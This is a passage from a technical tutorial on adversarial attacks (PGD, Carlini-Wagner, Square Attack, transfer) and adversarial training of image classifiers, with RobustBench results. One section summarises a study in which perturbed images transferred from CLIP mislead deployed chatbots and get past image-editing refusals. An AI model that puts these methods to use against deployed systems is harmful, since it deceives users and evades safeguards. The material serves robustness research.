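3. Project the result back into S. Under an ℓ∞ limit, a pixel that has moved further than ε from its original value goes back to exactly ε away, and a brightness below 0 or above 1 goes back to the nearest valid value.
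4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times.
5. Restart from other random points, and keep the input with the highest loss from any run.

Steps 2 and 3 together are

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y)) )

where Π stands for the projection. In the one-number example, with a step size of 0.25 and a start at zero to match FGSM, the search goes as follows:

| Step | δ | Loss | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
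| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.156 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.125 | −0.5 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.156 | 0.25 |

From here the search alternates between δ = 0.25 and δ = 0.5 forever. An attacker who kept the last point could end up with a value of 0.125, so it is better to keep the best point found. The maximum is 0.167, at δ = 1/3, which steps of 0.25 from zero never reach.

Suppose the model changes its label once the loss passes 0.16. Any δ between about 0.27 and 0.40 would then fool it, but neither FGSM nor this run of PGD finds one, so a defender who relied on them would count the input as safe. Because an attack can miss the worst input, it gives only a lower bound on the worst loss, and the accuracy a model keeps under attack is only an upper bound on its true robust accuracy.

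On real networks, taking many steps instead of one can make an attack far more successful. Carlini and Wagner tried to make Inception v3, a network trained on the large photograph collection ImageNet, assign randomly chosen wrong labels to images. With each attack free to use any ε, the one-step attack succeeded on 2% of the images and a many-step version on 99%.

### Many peaks of similar height

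The one-number example has a single peak, but a network's loss over thousands of pixel values may have many, and a search that only climbs could get stuck on a low one. Mądry and colleagues therefore took five images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10 and ran PGD from 100,000 random points in the allowed set around each image, until the loss stopped rising. They tested both ordinary networks and networks hardened by adversarial training.

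The runs ended at many different peaks. Two peaks were typically about as far apart as two random points in S, and the loss dipped between them. Some of the changes pointed partly against the gradient at the original image, so an attack that only follows that gradient would not have found them. But the final losses for each image were close together, and none of the 100,000 runs ended far above the rest.

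From this, Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no attacker who uses only the gradient of the loss will find much higher peaks than PGD does. They call such attacks first-order attacks, and if they are right, a model that withstands PGD withstands all of them. They acknowledge that isolated, much higher peaks could exist. They would probably have missed a peak that only one starting point in ten million leads to, and ten images are a small sample.

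Later attacks on the same group's hardened networks mostly support the conjecture. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, built a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. It reached higher losses than PGD with a fixed step, but lowered the CIFAR-10 network's accuracy only from a reported 47.0% to 44.8%. The MNIST result fits the conjecture less well, because the improved PGD left that network with 90.6% accuracy, while a search that used no gradients left it with 88.6%. This doesn't refute the conjecture, which is about first-order attacks, but it does show that a model that withstands PGD may still be vulnerable to other attacks.

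### What the Carlini–Wagner attack optimises

PGD fixes the size of the change and looks for the highest loss. Carlini and Wagner turned this round and looked for the smallest change that produces a chosen label *t*. Their attack uses the logits, the raw scores that a classifier calculates for each label before converting them into probabilities. In its ℓ2 version, it minimises

‖δ‖₂² + c · f(x + δ)

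where

f(x′) = max( highest logit of any other label − logit of *t*, −κ )

The first term is the squared length of the change. If κ = 0 and the logits are 9 for "panda" and 4 for "gibbon", the target, then f is 5, and the search lowers it by closing the gap. Once "gibbon" is ahead, f stays at zero and only the length is left to reduce. The constant c sets the weight of closing the gap relative to keeping the change small. If c is too low, the label never flips, and if it is too high, the search gives too little weight to size, so the attack tries different values of c and favours the smallest that works. With a larger κ, the search continues until the target leads by κ.

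To keep the result a valid picture, the attack writes each brightness as ½(tanh(*w*) + 1), which always lies between 0 and 1, and searches over *w*. It then rounds to the 256 levels of an ordinary image file and, if rounding spoils the attack, adjusts single pixels until it works again. Against Inception v3, the ℓ∞ version needed to change pixels by only about 0.004 on average to cause some error. That is about one brightness level, so these pictures, unlike the altered panda, can be saved as ordinary files.

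The logits matter because the gradient of a loss based on probabilities can round to zero. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, depends only on the correct label's probability. If the correct label's logit is 10 and the only other label's is 0, that probability is about 0.99995 and the gradient is tiny. PGD can still work because it uses only the gradient's sign. But if a defender multiplies both logits by 20, the model assigns the same labels as before, while the computer rounds the probability to 1 and the gradient to zero, leaving PGD with no direction to follow. Carlini and Wagner found that a defence called defensive distillation had stopped several earlier attacks in this way. The gap between logits does not flatten out like this, so attackers often use it as the loss for PGD.

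### Searching by queries

A black-box attacker cannot calculate a gradient, but can estimate one if the model returns its scores. The attacker changes the input slightly in some direction, and the change in the score gives the slope in that direction. Repeating this for every value in a 224-by-224 colour picture would take about 150,000 queries for one gradient, so attackers sample random directions instead, which still takes many queries.

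Random search doesn't need a gradient estimate. In *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019), the ℓ∞ version starts by covering the picture with vertical stripes one pixel wide, each shifted by plus or minus ε. It then picks a square at a random position, sets the colour shifts inside it to plus or minus ε, and sends the new picture to the model. If the correct label's lead over the highest-scoring other label has shrunk, the attack keeps the square. Otherwise, it discards the square. The squares get smaller as the search goes on, much as a gradient search might reduce its step size.

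This search beat the gradient attacks on the hardened MNIST network. On the CIFAR-10 network it did worse than the improved PGD, leaving accuracy at 53.1% rather than 44.8%. Gradients usually help, but a search that ignores them still works when a defence has hidden or distorted them.

Some models return only a label, so an attacker can't tell whether a change that left the label the same was a step in the right direction. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) accordingly describes attacks with access to scores as generally stronger.

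### Transfer from one model to another

An attacker can also search for a damaging input on a model they can examine, then send it to the target, which they can't, as in the substitute-model attack from 2013. Goodfellow and colleagues suggested that this works because models trained for the same task learn similar weights, so changing an input in the same direction harms them all. They altered images of digits to attack a deep network, then gave the same images to a much simpler linear model. When both models were wrong, their answers matched 84.6% of the time.

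Mądry and colleagues measured how well adversarial examples transfer between separately trained copies of a CIFAR-10 network. PGD examples made on one ordinary copy reduced another ordinary copy's accuracy to 0.0%. A hardened copy was 86.0% accurate on examples from an ordinary network, 64.2% on examples from another hardened one, and 50.0% on examples made using the hardened copy's own gradients. Its accuracy on unaltered images was 87.3%, so someone who tested it only with examples from an ordinary network would have concluded that attacks barely affected it.

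Transfer also works against commercial systems. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (May 2026), Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues tested six deployed models that answer questions about pictures: GPT 5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.2, Qwen 3.6 Plus and Llama 4 Maverick. They had no access to the models' internals, so they ran ordinary PGD on several public CLIP models. These turn pictures and captions into lists of numbers, called embeddings, which are similar when a picture and caption match. They searched for small changes to a picture that made its embedding resemble that of a different picture or phrase. In most tests, each pixel value could change by at most 8/255.

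In one test, Zhang and colleagues altered eight photographs of well-documented historical events and asked the models whether the pictures were genuine. Depending on the model, between 37.5% and 100% of the answers called the event fake. In another, they altered portraits of ten celebrities so that each would pass for one of the others. Four models failed to name the right person in 84% to 96% of cases, but named the intended wrong person in only 22% to 54%. This test left out GPT and Claude because both decline to identify people. Image generators that had refused to edit certain pictures accepted altered versions of them in 70% to 100% of cases.

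The attack almost never produced the intended identity with ε at 4/255. Pictures with prominent text were harder to disguise, apparently because the models read the text, and some of them needed an ε of 32/255. Against Gemini, the success rate peaked at 10,000 search steps and then fell slightly, which suggests that the changes had become too specific to the CLIP models. But a real attacker could try many pictures in private and publish only one that works, so the success rates understate the danger.

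These results bear on the dispute about whether real attackers need small changes. Gilmer and colleagues had found no convincing case in which an attacker needs the change to go unnoticed. Zhang and colleagues propose the case of someone who asks a chatbot about a picture. That person can see the picture too, and will trust a false answer only if nothing looks wrong. The changes Zhang and colleagues make don't fully meet this standard, since an attentive viewer can sometimes see them, but a false claim can spread even if some people notice.

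### Steps, step size, restarts and loss

The hardened MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues shows what extra searching buys. The middle column counts gradient calculations per image:

| Attack | Calculations | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 1 | 95.6% |
| PGD, 40 steps | 40 | 93.2% |
| PGD, 100 steps | 100 | 91.8% |
| PGD, 40 steps, 20 starts | 800 | 90.4% |
| PGD, 100 steps, 20 starts | 2,000 | 89.3% |

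The last attack takes 50 times as much computation as the second and finds errors on another 3.9% of the images. The extra computation is worthwhile for a final test, but not for a search that has to run again for every training example.

More steps help only if the step size is suitable. Large steps cover S quickly but overshoot the peaks, while an attack with very small steps may use them all before it reaches a peak. Croce and Hein found that with a fixed step size the loss usually levels off after a few steps, so the number of steps is a poor measure of an attack's strength. Their version of PGD, Auto-PGD, starts with steps of 2ε and checks its progress at set points. If fewer than three-quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving, it halves the step size and returns to the best point so far. In the one-number example, halving the step at δ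 = 0.25 leads to δ = 0.375 and a loss of 0.164, which is enough to flip the label, as PGD had failed to do. Researchers still test models with Auto-PGD, as in *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026).

The choice of loss can matter more than the step size. Across 43 hardened models, Auto-PGD with cross-entropy left an average accuracy of 54.0%, against 54.8% for the best fixed-step version. Replacing cross-entropy with the gap between logits lowered the average to 49.5%. Croce and Hein's loss, which divides that gap by the distance between the highest and third-highest logits so that rescaling the logits has no effect, lowered it to 48.5%. For one CIFAR-10 model, cross-entropy left an accuracy of 79.7% and Croce and Hein's loss left 44.5%. But no loss works best on every model. On the hardened MNIST network, 40 steps with the Carlini–Wagner loss left 94.0%, slightly more than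 cross-entropy. It is therefore safer to try several searches and count an input as broken if any of them succeeds, as the standard test suite AutoAttack does.

Some results show that the search was too weak. If random queries or transferred examples do more damage than a gradient search with full access to the model, the gradient search has missed more damaging inputs. If accuracy keeps falling as the tester adds steps or restarts, the search hasn't finished. A model's accuracy under the worst attack also can't exceed its clean accuracy, because S includes leaving the input unchanged. A CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained on FGSM examples got 87.4% of unaltered images right and 90.9% of images altered by FGSM, but seven steps of PGD reduced its accuracy to 0.0%. The network had learned to recognise the narrow range of patterns that FGSM produces.

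## Training the model against the worst input

Adversarial training puts the search for the worst input inside the ordinary training loop. Mądry and colleagues trained their hardened networks like this:

1. Draw a batch, a small random group of training examples with their labels.
2. For each example, run PGD from a random point in S against the model's current parameters, and keep the altered input.
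3. Calculate the gradient of the loss on the altered inputs with respect to the parameters, and move the parameters a little in the direction that lowers the loss.
4. Repeat with the next batch.

Only step 2 differs from ordinary training. PGD needs no restarts here because the program gives each example a new random start on each of its many passes through the training set.

With changes of up to 0.3 per coordinate, the worst input for the linear model w = (2, −1, 0.5) was (0.3, 0.7, −0.1), which scored −0.15. One update on that input with a step size of 1 changes the weights to about (2.16, −0.62, 0.45). The worst-case score rises to 0.17, so no allowed change flips the label. The same update on the unaltered input gives (2.17, −0.88, 0.56) and a worst-case score of −0.02, so the attack still works.

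After four adversarial updates, the second weight has become positive, so the attacker now does more damage by lowering the second coordinate to 0.1 than by raising it to 0.7. The altered input from the first round is no longer the worst one. This is why the program computes new attacks for every batch instead of preparing attacked images in advance.

### Danskin's theorem

Step 3 treats the altered input as fixed, although the worst input depends on the parameters and will move when they do. J. M. Danskin proved in the 1960s, in work on allocating weapons, that the calculation can often ignore this. Write φ(θ) for the worst-case loss on one example, and δ* for the change that causes it. If S is closed and bounded, the loss has a continuous gradient in θ, and δ* is the only worst change, then

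∇φ(θ) = ∇_θ L(θ, x + δ*, y)

The right-hand side is what step 3 calculates.

For example, adding a single model parameter, θ, to the earlier one-number loss, δ − 1.5δ², can give θδ − 1.5δ². For θ between −3 and 3, the worst change is δ = θ/3, and the worst-case loss is θ²/6, which has a slope of θ/3. If δ is instead held fixed, the slope of θδ − 1.5δ² with respect to θ is δ, which at the worst change is also θ/3. The two slopes match because the loss is flat in δ at its peak, so the slight shift in the worst change as θ varies doesn't affect the slope.

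At θ = 1, the correct slope is 0.333. The best point PGD found earlier, δ = 0.25, gives a slope of 0.25, and FGSM's δ = 1 gives a slope of 1. Both would move θ in the right direction, but FGSM's slope is three times the correct value.

The usual limits on the size of a change make S closed and bounded, but real networks may not meet the other two conditions. Their loss has kinks, for example where a ReLU (a function that replaces negative numbers with zero) switches on. Mądry and colleagues argue that the kinks take up so little of the space that training will practically never land on one. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) extends the theorem to some kinds of kink, but the result still applies only if the input is exactly the worst one.

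Projected gradient descent (PGD) isn't guaranteed to find the worst perturbation in the allowed set S. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) therefore states that Danskin's theorem, which requires an exact maximum, does not strictly apply to adversarial training, though the training works well in practice. Mądry and colleagues argue that any peak PGD finds is the highest in some smaller part of S, so the update at least lowers the loss there.

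*Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* gives a small example of how a bad enough search can still stop training altogether. The model's output is θx with negative values set to zero, the correct output is 0, and the loss is the output squared. The input x starts at 0, and the attacker may move it by up to 1. At θ = 1, the worst input is 1, with a loss of 1. But the loss is flat at x = 0, so a gradient search that starts there never moves. The gradient for θ is then also zero, so training never reaches θ = 0, where the worst-case loss is zero. A random start avoids this problem only half the time, because the loss is also flat for every negative input.

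The condition that δ* be unique caused the most trouble. Mądry and colleagues had concluded from Danskin's theorem that the gradient at *any* worst input gives a direction that lowers the worst-case loss, as long as that gradient isn't zero. *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) proved this wrong. Cevher, a member of the group, gives the counterexample in a lecture, *Adversarial training should be cast as a non-zero sum game*. Let the loss be θδ, with δ between −1 and 1, so that the worst-case loss is |θ|. At θ = 0, every δ is equally bad. If the search returns δ = 1, the gradient is 1, so training lowers θ and the worst-case loss rises, however small the step.

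The original proof showed that a step along the gradient raises the worst-case loss, and assumed that the opposite step lowers it. If the worst-case loss is |θ|, both steps raise it at θ = 0. That θ is already optimal, but the same failure can occur where the worst-case loss could still be reduced. An example is the loss a + 3bδ, with parameters a and b, at b = 0. An update on δ = 1 lowers a by a small amount t and b by 3t. This changes the worst-case loss by −t + 9t, an increase of 8t, although lowering a alone would have reduced it.

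Exact ties are probably rare in real networks, but near-ties are common. Cevher shows, as Mądry's group had found, that searches from different starting points end at changes to the input that are far apart but have similar losses. Latorre and colleagues designed a corrected update that was more stable and made CIFAR-10 networks robust faster early in training. Yet plain PGD training still does better on networks that use ReLUs and batch normalisation, a standard rescaling of each layer's values, and Latorre's group admits that current theory can't explain why. The case for the usual update is therefore mainly experimental. When Mądry and colleagues trained with it, the loss on attacked training examples fell steadily.

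### The 2017 results

On MNIST, Mądry and colleagues trained a network with ε = 0.3 and 40 PGD steps of 0.01. With ordinary training, the same network was 99.2% accurate on unaltered digits but only 6.4% accurate under FGSM. After adversarial training, it was 98.8% accurate on unaltered digits and 89.3% accurate under the strongest attack they tried.

CIFAR-10 was much harder. There they used ε = 8/255 and seven steps of 2/255, and trained two networks, one with layers ten times as wide as the other's:

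| Network | Trained on | Unaltered | FGSM | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | Unaltered images | 92.7% | 27.5% | 0.8% |
| Narrow | FGSM images | 87.4% | 90.9% | 0.0% |
| Narrow | PGD images | 79.4% | 51.7% | 43.7% |
| Wide | Unaltered images | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |
| Wide | FGSM images | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
| Wide | PGD images | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

Training on FGSM images gave no protection against PGD at either width. Mądry and colleagues expect this training to work better when ε is small, because the loss is then often close enough to linear for FGSM and PGD to find similar changes to an image.

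Network size mattered more than it does in ordinary training. One set of experiments used a series of MNIST networks, each twice the size of the last. The small ones learned to classify digits from unaltered images, but when trained on PGD images they ended up giving every digit the same label. An attacker can't change a constant output, so a model that always gives all ten digits equal probability has a loss of ln 10, or about 2.30, under any attack. Training can settle on this solution when the network is too small to reach a lower loss under attack. Larger networks reached lower losses.

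Mądry and colleagues also looked inside the hardened MNIST network. Its first layer had 32 filters, small grids of weights that slide across the picture, but the network used only three of them. Each had a single non-zero weight, so it only scaled each pixel and set values below a threshold to zero. No change of up to ε can affect a pixel that lies more than ε below the threshold. The team also tried building these features into a network by hand, without adversarial training, but PGD fooled that network on every test image. Thresholds protect only against changes up to a certain size, which fits the sharp drop in the hardened network's accuracy just beyond ε = 0.3. This limit may also help explain why Gilmer and colleagues could reduce that accuracy to 0% by altering the background freely.

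### The cost of each attack step

Each PGD step requires one gradient calculation through the whole network, which is about as much work as an ordinary training update. An adversarial update with k attack steps therefore takes about k + 1 times as much computation as an ordinary one. This is about 8 times as much for Mądry's CIFAR-10 training, 41 times for the MNIST training, and twice as much for an attack with a single step.

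Training can take less computation if a single backward pass through the network provides the gradients for both the parameters and the input. A method called Free-AT does this, repeating each batch several times so that the attack builds up while the model learns.

Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, compared PGD training with about twenty cheaper methods. All of them trained the same mid-sized network, ResNet-18, for 100 epochs (passes through the training set), with no extra images. These are some of the CIFAR-10 results, averaged over three runs, with accuracy under the AutoAttack suite:

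| Method | Unaltered | AutoAttack | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 85.4% | 44.3% | 116 minutes |
| PGD with averaged weights | 82.4% | 50.5% | 117 minutes |
| FGSM | 69.2% | 37.3% | 33 minutes |
| FGSM from a random start | 77.7% | 43.1% | 32 minutes |
| Free-AT | 75.2% | 44.3% | 33 minutes |
| GradAlign | 79.4% | 48.0% | 94 minutes |
| LIET | 80.7% | 50.0% | 43 minutes |

Averaging the weights keeps a second copy of the parameters and moves it slightly towards the current ones after each batch, here by 0.05% of the difference. This smooths out the jumps of individual updates. With PGD training, averaging raised accuracy on attacked images by more than six points and took about one extra minute, but it lowered accuracy on unaltered images by three points.

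### Catastrophic overfitting

Plain FGSM scores 37.3% in the table rather than zero because Pan and Yao saved a copy of the network, called a checkpoint, after each epoch and chose for testing the one that did best against ten-step PGD on 1,000 images held back from training. Without that precaution, single-step training can end in a collapse to no robustness, which researchers call catastrophic overfitting.

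*Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026) describes an FGSM run on CIFAR-10 in which accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 45% to 0.5% within a single epoch, while the network went on resisting FGSM. Pan repeated the training, saving the network more often, and found that most of the fall took about 75 batches, a fifth of an epoch. Over one stretch of 100 batches, accuracy under PGD dropped from 44% to 11% while accuracy on unaltered images rose from 73% to 80%. FGSM had stopped finding damaging changes, so the program was in effect training on unaltered images.

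Solving the optimisation problem does not require undoing this collapse. Pan moved in a straight line from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones, recalculating the attack at each point. The training loss varied by at most 7.5% along this line, but the network lost 69% to 77% of its robust accuracy.

*Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) offers another explanation, treating the collapse as overfitting to a trigger. The network learns to react to the pattern that the one-step attack leaves in a picture, much as a network with a backdoor reacts to a planted pattern. The two explanations are compatible, since Pan describes how the weights move and this paper describes what the network has learned after the weights have moved.

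Wong, Rice and Kolter introduced the first popular remedy in 2020, adding a random change to the image before the FGSM step. *SORA* (2026) groups later remedies into a few families, including more randomness, penalties on abnormal attacked examples, and step sizes that adapt during training. A random start helps on average, but in Pan and Yao's CIFAR-10 runs its score had a standard deviation of 5.3 points, compared with 0.15 for PGD with averaged weights. GradAlign penalises the network when its gradients at neighbouring points differ, which makes training steadier but nearly as slow as with PGD.

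Pan's own remedy uses the averaged weights, whose accuracy under PGD stayed between 44% and 46% throughout the collapse. When accuracy on the held-back images falls more than 8 points below its best, the program replaces the current weights with the averaged ones. In one run, this limit of 8 points gave a final accuracy of 50.6% under AutoAttack. But with a limit of 10, the program reset the weights one epoch later, when the averaged weights had already deteriorated, and the run ended at 7.9%.

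Pan added this safeguard to a new single-step method that had collapsed in two of four runs, and none of the four guarded runs collapsed. Pan notes that four runs without a collapse are still compatible with a true collapse rate as high as 53%. The safeguard also fails with plain FGSM training, where the averaged weights eventually drift too.

### Robust overfitting

PGD training can overfit gradually. Rice, Wong and Kolter reported in *Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2020) that accuracy under attack keeps rising on the training images long after it has started to fall on new ones. Engineers can usually continue ordinary training until the training loss is close to zero without much harm, but in PGD training the extra epochs make the model less robust to attacks on new images.

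Their solution was early stopping, which means measuring robust accuracy on held-back images during training and keeping the best checkpoint. They found that this alone matched the gains of almost all the more elaborate methods published since Mądry's. A new method therefore has to beat PGD training with early stopping. The held-back images must not come from the test set, because using test images to choose the checkpoint would inflate the final score.

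Robey, Latorre and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, link robust overfitting to the min-max formula itself. The formula is zero-sum because the attacker maximises the same loss that the defender minimises. Cross-entropy is a sensible loss for the defender, since a low enough value rules out an error, but not for the attacker, since a high value doesn't guarantee one. Suppose one change to the input gives the correct label a probability of 0.40 and two wrong labels 0.30 each, while another gives the correct label 0.45 and one wrong label 0.55. The first change has the higher loss, 0.92 against 0.80, but only the second causes an error.

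In their alternative, the attacker tries each wrong label in turn, maximising the lead of its logit over the correct label's. The defender still minimises cross-entropy on the result. Cevher shows training curves with robust overfitting for PGD training but none for this version. If the attacker runs the full search for every wrong label, attacking one image with ten labels and ten steps takes 90 gradient calculations instead of 10.

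### TRADES: a weight between clean and robust behaviour

Min-max training gives no direct credit for getting the unaltered image right. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split the goal in two. Their method, TRADES, minimises

E[ L(θ, x, y) + β · max over δ in S of KL( p(x) ‖ p(x + δ) ) ]

Here p(x) is the list of probabilities that the model gives to the labels, and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one such list is from another and is zero when they are the same. The first term is the ordinary loss on the unaltered input. The second term measures how much an attacker can change the model's answer, whether or not that answer is correct, and β sets its weight.

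For the two linear models and the input used earlier, the ordinary losses were 0.341 for w and 0.437 for w′. An attacker who can change each coordinate by up to 0.3 can cause a divergence of 0.126 for w but only 0.011 for w′. The totals, loss plus β times divergence, are equal at β ≈ 0.83, and w has the lower total below that value and w′ above it. Plain adversarial training has no such setting, so a defender could only change S or mix in unaltered examples.

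The second term doesn't use the label, so the model can also train on unlabelled images. But if the model is wrong about an image, the term rewards it for giving the same wrong answer nearby, and the first term has to correct that. The search has to start from a small random change to the image, because the divergence is at its minimum at the unaltered image and its gradient there is zero.

### Larger networks and generated images

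Robust overfitting suggests that a shortage of training images limits networks before their capacity does. In *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (2021), Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues trained image generators on only the original training set, then added the generated images to the data for adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, with perturbations of up to 8/255, this raised the best robust accuracy achieved without outside data by nearly nine percentage points.

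The gain probably comes from the many plausible images that lie between the training examples, where training would otherwise not constrain the network's output. It cannot come from new photographs, because the generator had seen only the original images.

Pan and Yao note that leading models on the RobustBench leaderboard now train on hundreds of millions of generated images. They worry that among so many, some will closely resemble test images and inflate the scores. For this reason, and because the leaderboard mixes networks of very different sizes, they excluded extra data from their own comparison. Their comparison is therefore a fair test of training methods, but a poor guide to how robust a network can become when its developers use everything available.

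### Recent changes to the recipe, under the same test

On CIFAR-10, the recent methods in that comparison have mostly made training cheaper. LIET, which Pan, Yao and others published in 2025, removes information about the label during training so that the network can't learn to read it from the attack. Under AutoAttack it comes within half a point of PGD with averaged weights, in 37% of the time. Pan's guarded method closes the rest of the gap:

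| Dataset | PGD with averaged weights | LIET | Pan's guarded method |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 50.5% | 50.0% | 50.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 26.9% | 26.6% | 27.2% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 19.8% | 19.9% | 20.5% |

The guarded method takes about 63 minutes on CIFAR-10, roughly half as long as PGD. The safeguard never activated on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, which are harder datasets with 100 and 200 labels, so the gains there come from the new loss. Pan tuned the weights of that loss separately for each dataset.

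Older methods seem to perform about as well. *Robust Alignment* (2026) compares several on a similar network, using AutoAttack on CIFAR-10. AWP, a 2020 method that also trains against small damaging changes to the model's own weights, reached 50.1% accuracy, and SOVR, from 2023, reached 49.4%. For several years, the choice among good training methods has made little difference to robust accuracy for networks of this size trained without extra images.

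Two other papers from 2026 report larger gains, but their tests are harder to compare. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) describes an addition to the network that raised the combined robust accuracy of an adversarially trained ResNet-18 by 4.99 points, with a modest drop in accuracy on unaltered images. In Pan and Yao's runs, weight averaging alone improved PGD training by more than that, so the benefit depends on what the baseline includes.

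*Mitigating Error Amplification in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) reports a single-step method that outperformed two multi-step methods, MART and LAS-AWP, with about a tenth of the computation. That comparison used ten-step PGD, which can produce a different ranking of methods than AutoAttack. In Pan and Yao's comparison, SSAT kept 51.5% accuracy under fifty-step PGD but only 38.3% under AutoAttack.

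### Signs that training is going wrong

The training loss alone can look healthy in several of these failures, so engineers need other measurements:

| Failure | Sign |
|---|---|
| The network has learned the attack's pattern | Accuracy is higher on attacked images than on unaltered ones |
| Catastrophic overfitting | Accuracy under multi-step PGD collapses within an epoch, while accuracy under FGSM holds or rises |
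| Robust overfitting | Accuracy under attack rises on training images and falls on held-back ones |
| The network is too small, or S too large | Every input gets the same label, and with ten labels the loss stays near 2.30 |
| The inner search has stalled | The attack barely raises the loss, but a longer search or other starting points raise it a lot |

Catastrophic overfitting also has a brief warning sign. Pan compared the direction of the training attack with that of a PGD attack, using a measure that is 1 when they match and 0 when they are unrelated. This measure fell from 0.79 to 0.32 over the 200 to 300 batches before the collapse, so a check once per epoch would usually miss the drop.

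A weak check can be worse than none because it can hide a loss of robustness. During one collapse, robust accuracy measured with three-step PGD rose to 86%, while ten-step PGD showed that the network had lost nearly all its resistance. Even ten steps aren't always enough. One of Pan's runs without the safeguard still scored high against ten-step PGD on the held-back images after its robustness on the test set had gone, and Pan knows of no measurement on held-back images that would have revealed the loss.

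## What hardening costs and how far it goes

A paper on a hardened model usually gives its clean accuracy and its robust accuracy, but not what an ordinary model scores on the same task. A reader who sees a clean accuracy of 84% can't tell whether hardening cost two points or fifteen. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, supplied the missing comparison for 186 hardened image classifiers from the RobustBench leaderboard. ("Vanilla" is the field's slang for an ordinary, unhardened model.)

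### The loss of clean accuracy

The loss depends heavily on which ordinary model one compares with. Bunzel took the best and the median from public leaderboards, the best model available in the year the hardened one came out, and an ordinary network of the same design. These are some of the mean losses, in percentage points:

| Test | Hardened models | Against the best ordinary model | Against the same or a similar design | Against exactly the same design |
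|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 limit of 0.5 | 20 | 7.7 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 | 98 | 12.0 | 7.6 | 7.9 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ limit of 4/255 | 30 | 17.9 | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 | 38 | 29.5 | 17.5 | 14.0 |

The accuracy gap between a hardened model and the best ordinary model reflects other differences besides hardening. Some of the leading ordinary models had trained on hundreds of millions of outside pictures, and many used newer designs. Comparing models of the same design narrows the gap by 4 to 12 points, and the remaining gap is a better estimate of the accuracy lost to adversarial training itself.

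It is still a rough estimate. For 94 of the 184 models that Bunzel could match, nobody had published an ordinary accuracy for that exact network, so Bunzel used a related network instead. WideResNet-70-16, which many of the most robust models use, is compared with the smaller WideResNet-40-8. If an ordinary WideResNet-70-16 would be more accurate than its stand-in, hardening reduces accuracy by more than the table shows. The last column excludes models compared with stand-ins, but that leaves only ten models on CIFAR-100.

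The averages also include some old and weak models. The worst loss is 54.8 points, for a five-layer network trained so that its robustness could be proved. The smallest loss on CIFAR-10 under the ℓ∞ limit is 4.3 points, for a hybrid that combines a hardened classifier with an ordinary one. For the ten most robust models in each test, the mean loss against the best ordinary model is about 6 points on CIFAR-10, 13 on ImageNet and 21 on CIFAR-100.

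CIFAR-100 images are the same size as CIFAR-10 images, and the limit on the attacker is the same. But CIFAR-100 has ten times as many labels, so there are a tenth as many training images for each label.

### The best robust accuracy so far

Bunzel's most robust CIFAR-10 model has a clean accuracy of 93.60% and a robust accuracy of 75.28%, measured with AutoAttack. It uses MeanSparse, an operation added to a trained network to suppress small variations in its internal values. RobustBench ranks this model second because an attack adapted to MeanSparse reduced its robust accuracy to 73.10%. The same network without MeanSparse ranks first, with 93.68% clean and 73.71% robust accuracy. That network comes from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024).

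Robust accuracy has improved slowly for some years. On RobustBench, the 2017 network of Mądry and colleagues scores 44.0%, the best 2021 network trained on generated images scores 66.1%, and the best 2023 network scores 71.1%. Clean accuracy rose from 87.1% to above 93% over the same period, so researchers have not simply been trading clean accuracy for robustness.

The leaderboard has no CIFAR-10 entries from after 2024, but *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports 95.76% clean accuracy and 74.97% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. Its model is a transformer, which compares patches of the picture with one another, instead of the usual convolutional network, which slides small filters across the picture. Transformers had done badly on small datasets because they overfit, and training on 50 million generated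 images largely fixed this.

A diffusion model, the kind of generator that makes these images, learns by removing noise from pictures. In *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, Huang, Chen and Lin (2026) also used the model's internal representations, adding a term to the training loss that pulls the classifier's representation of an attacked image towards the diffusion model's. With a smaller transformer than Wu's best, this raised clean accuracy from 94.35% to 95.13% and robust accuracy from 71.31% to 72.03%. The same network kept 91.74% accuracy when the attacker could change each pixel value by at most 2/255, so most of its failures require larger changes than that.

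### When a hardened model makes fewer errors

Suppose a defender must choose between the best ordinary CIFAR-10 model, with 99.5% clean accuracy, and Bartoldson's hardened one. Assume every attack on the ordinary model succeeds, since RobustBench lists an ordinary network at 0.0% accuracy under attack. If 50 of every 1,000 inputs are attacks, the ordinary model makes about 55 errors and the hardened one 73. If 100 are attacks, the ordinary model makes about 105 and the hardened one 83.

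Let p be the share of inputs that are attacks. The hardened model loses 5.82 points of accuracy on the ordinary inputs and gains 73.71 on the attacked ones, so the two models make equally many errors when

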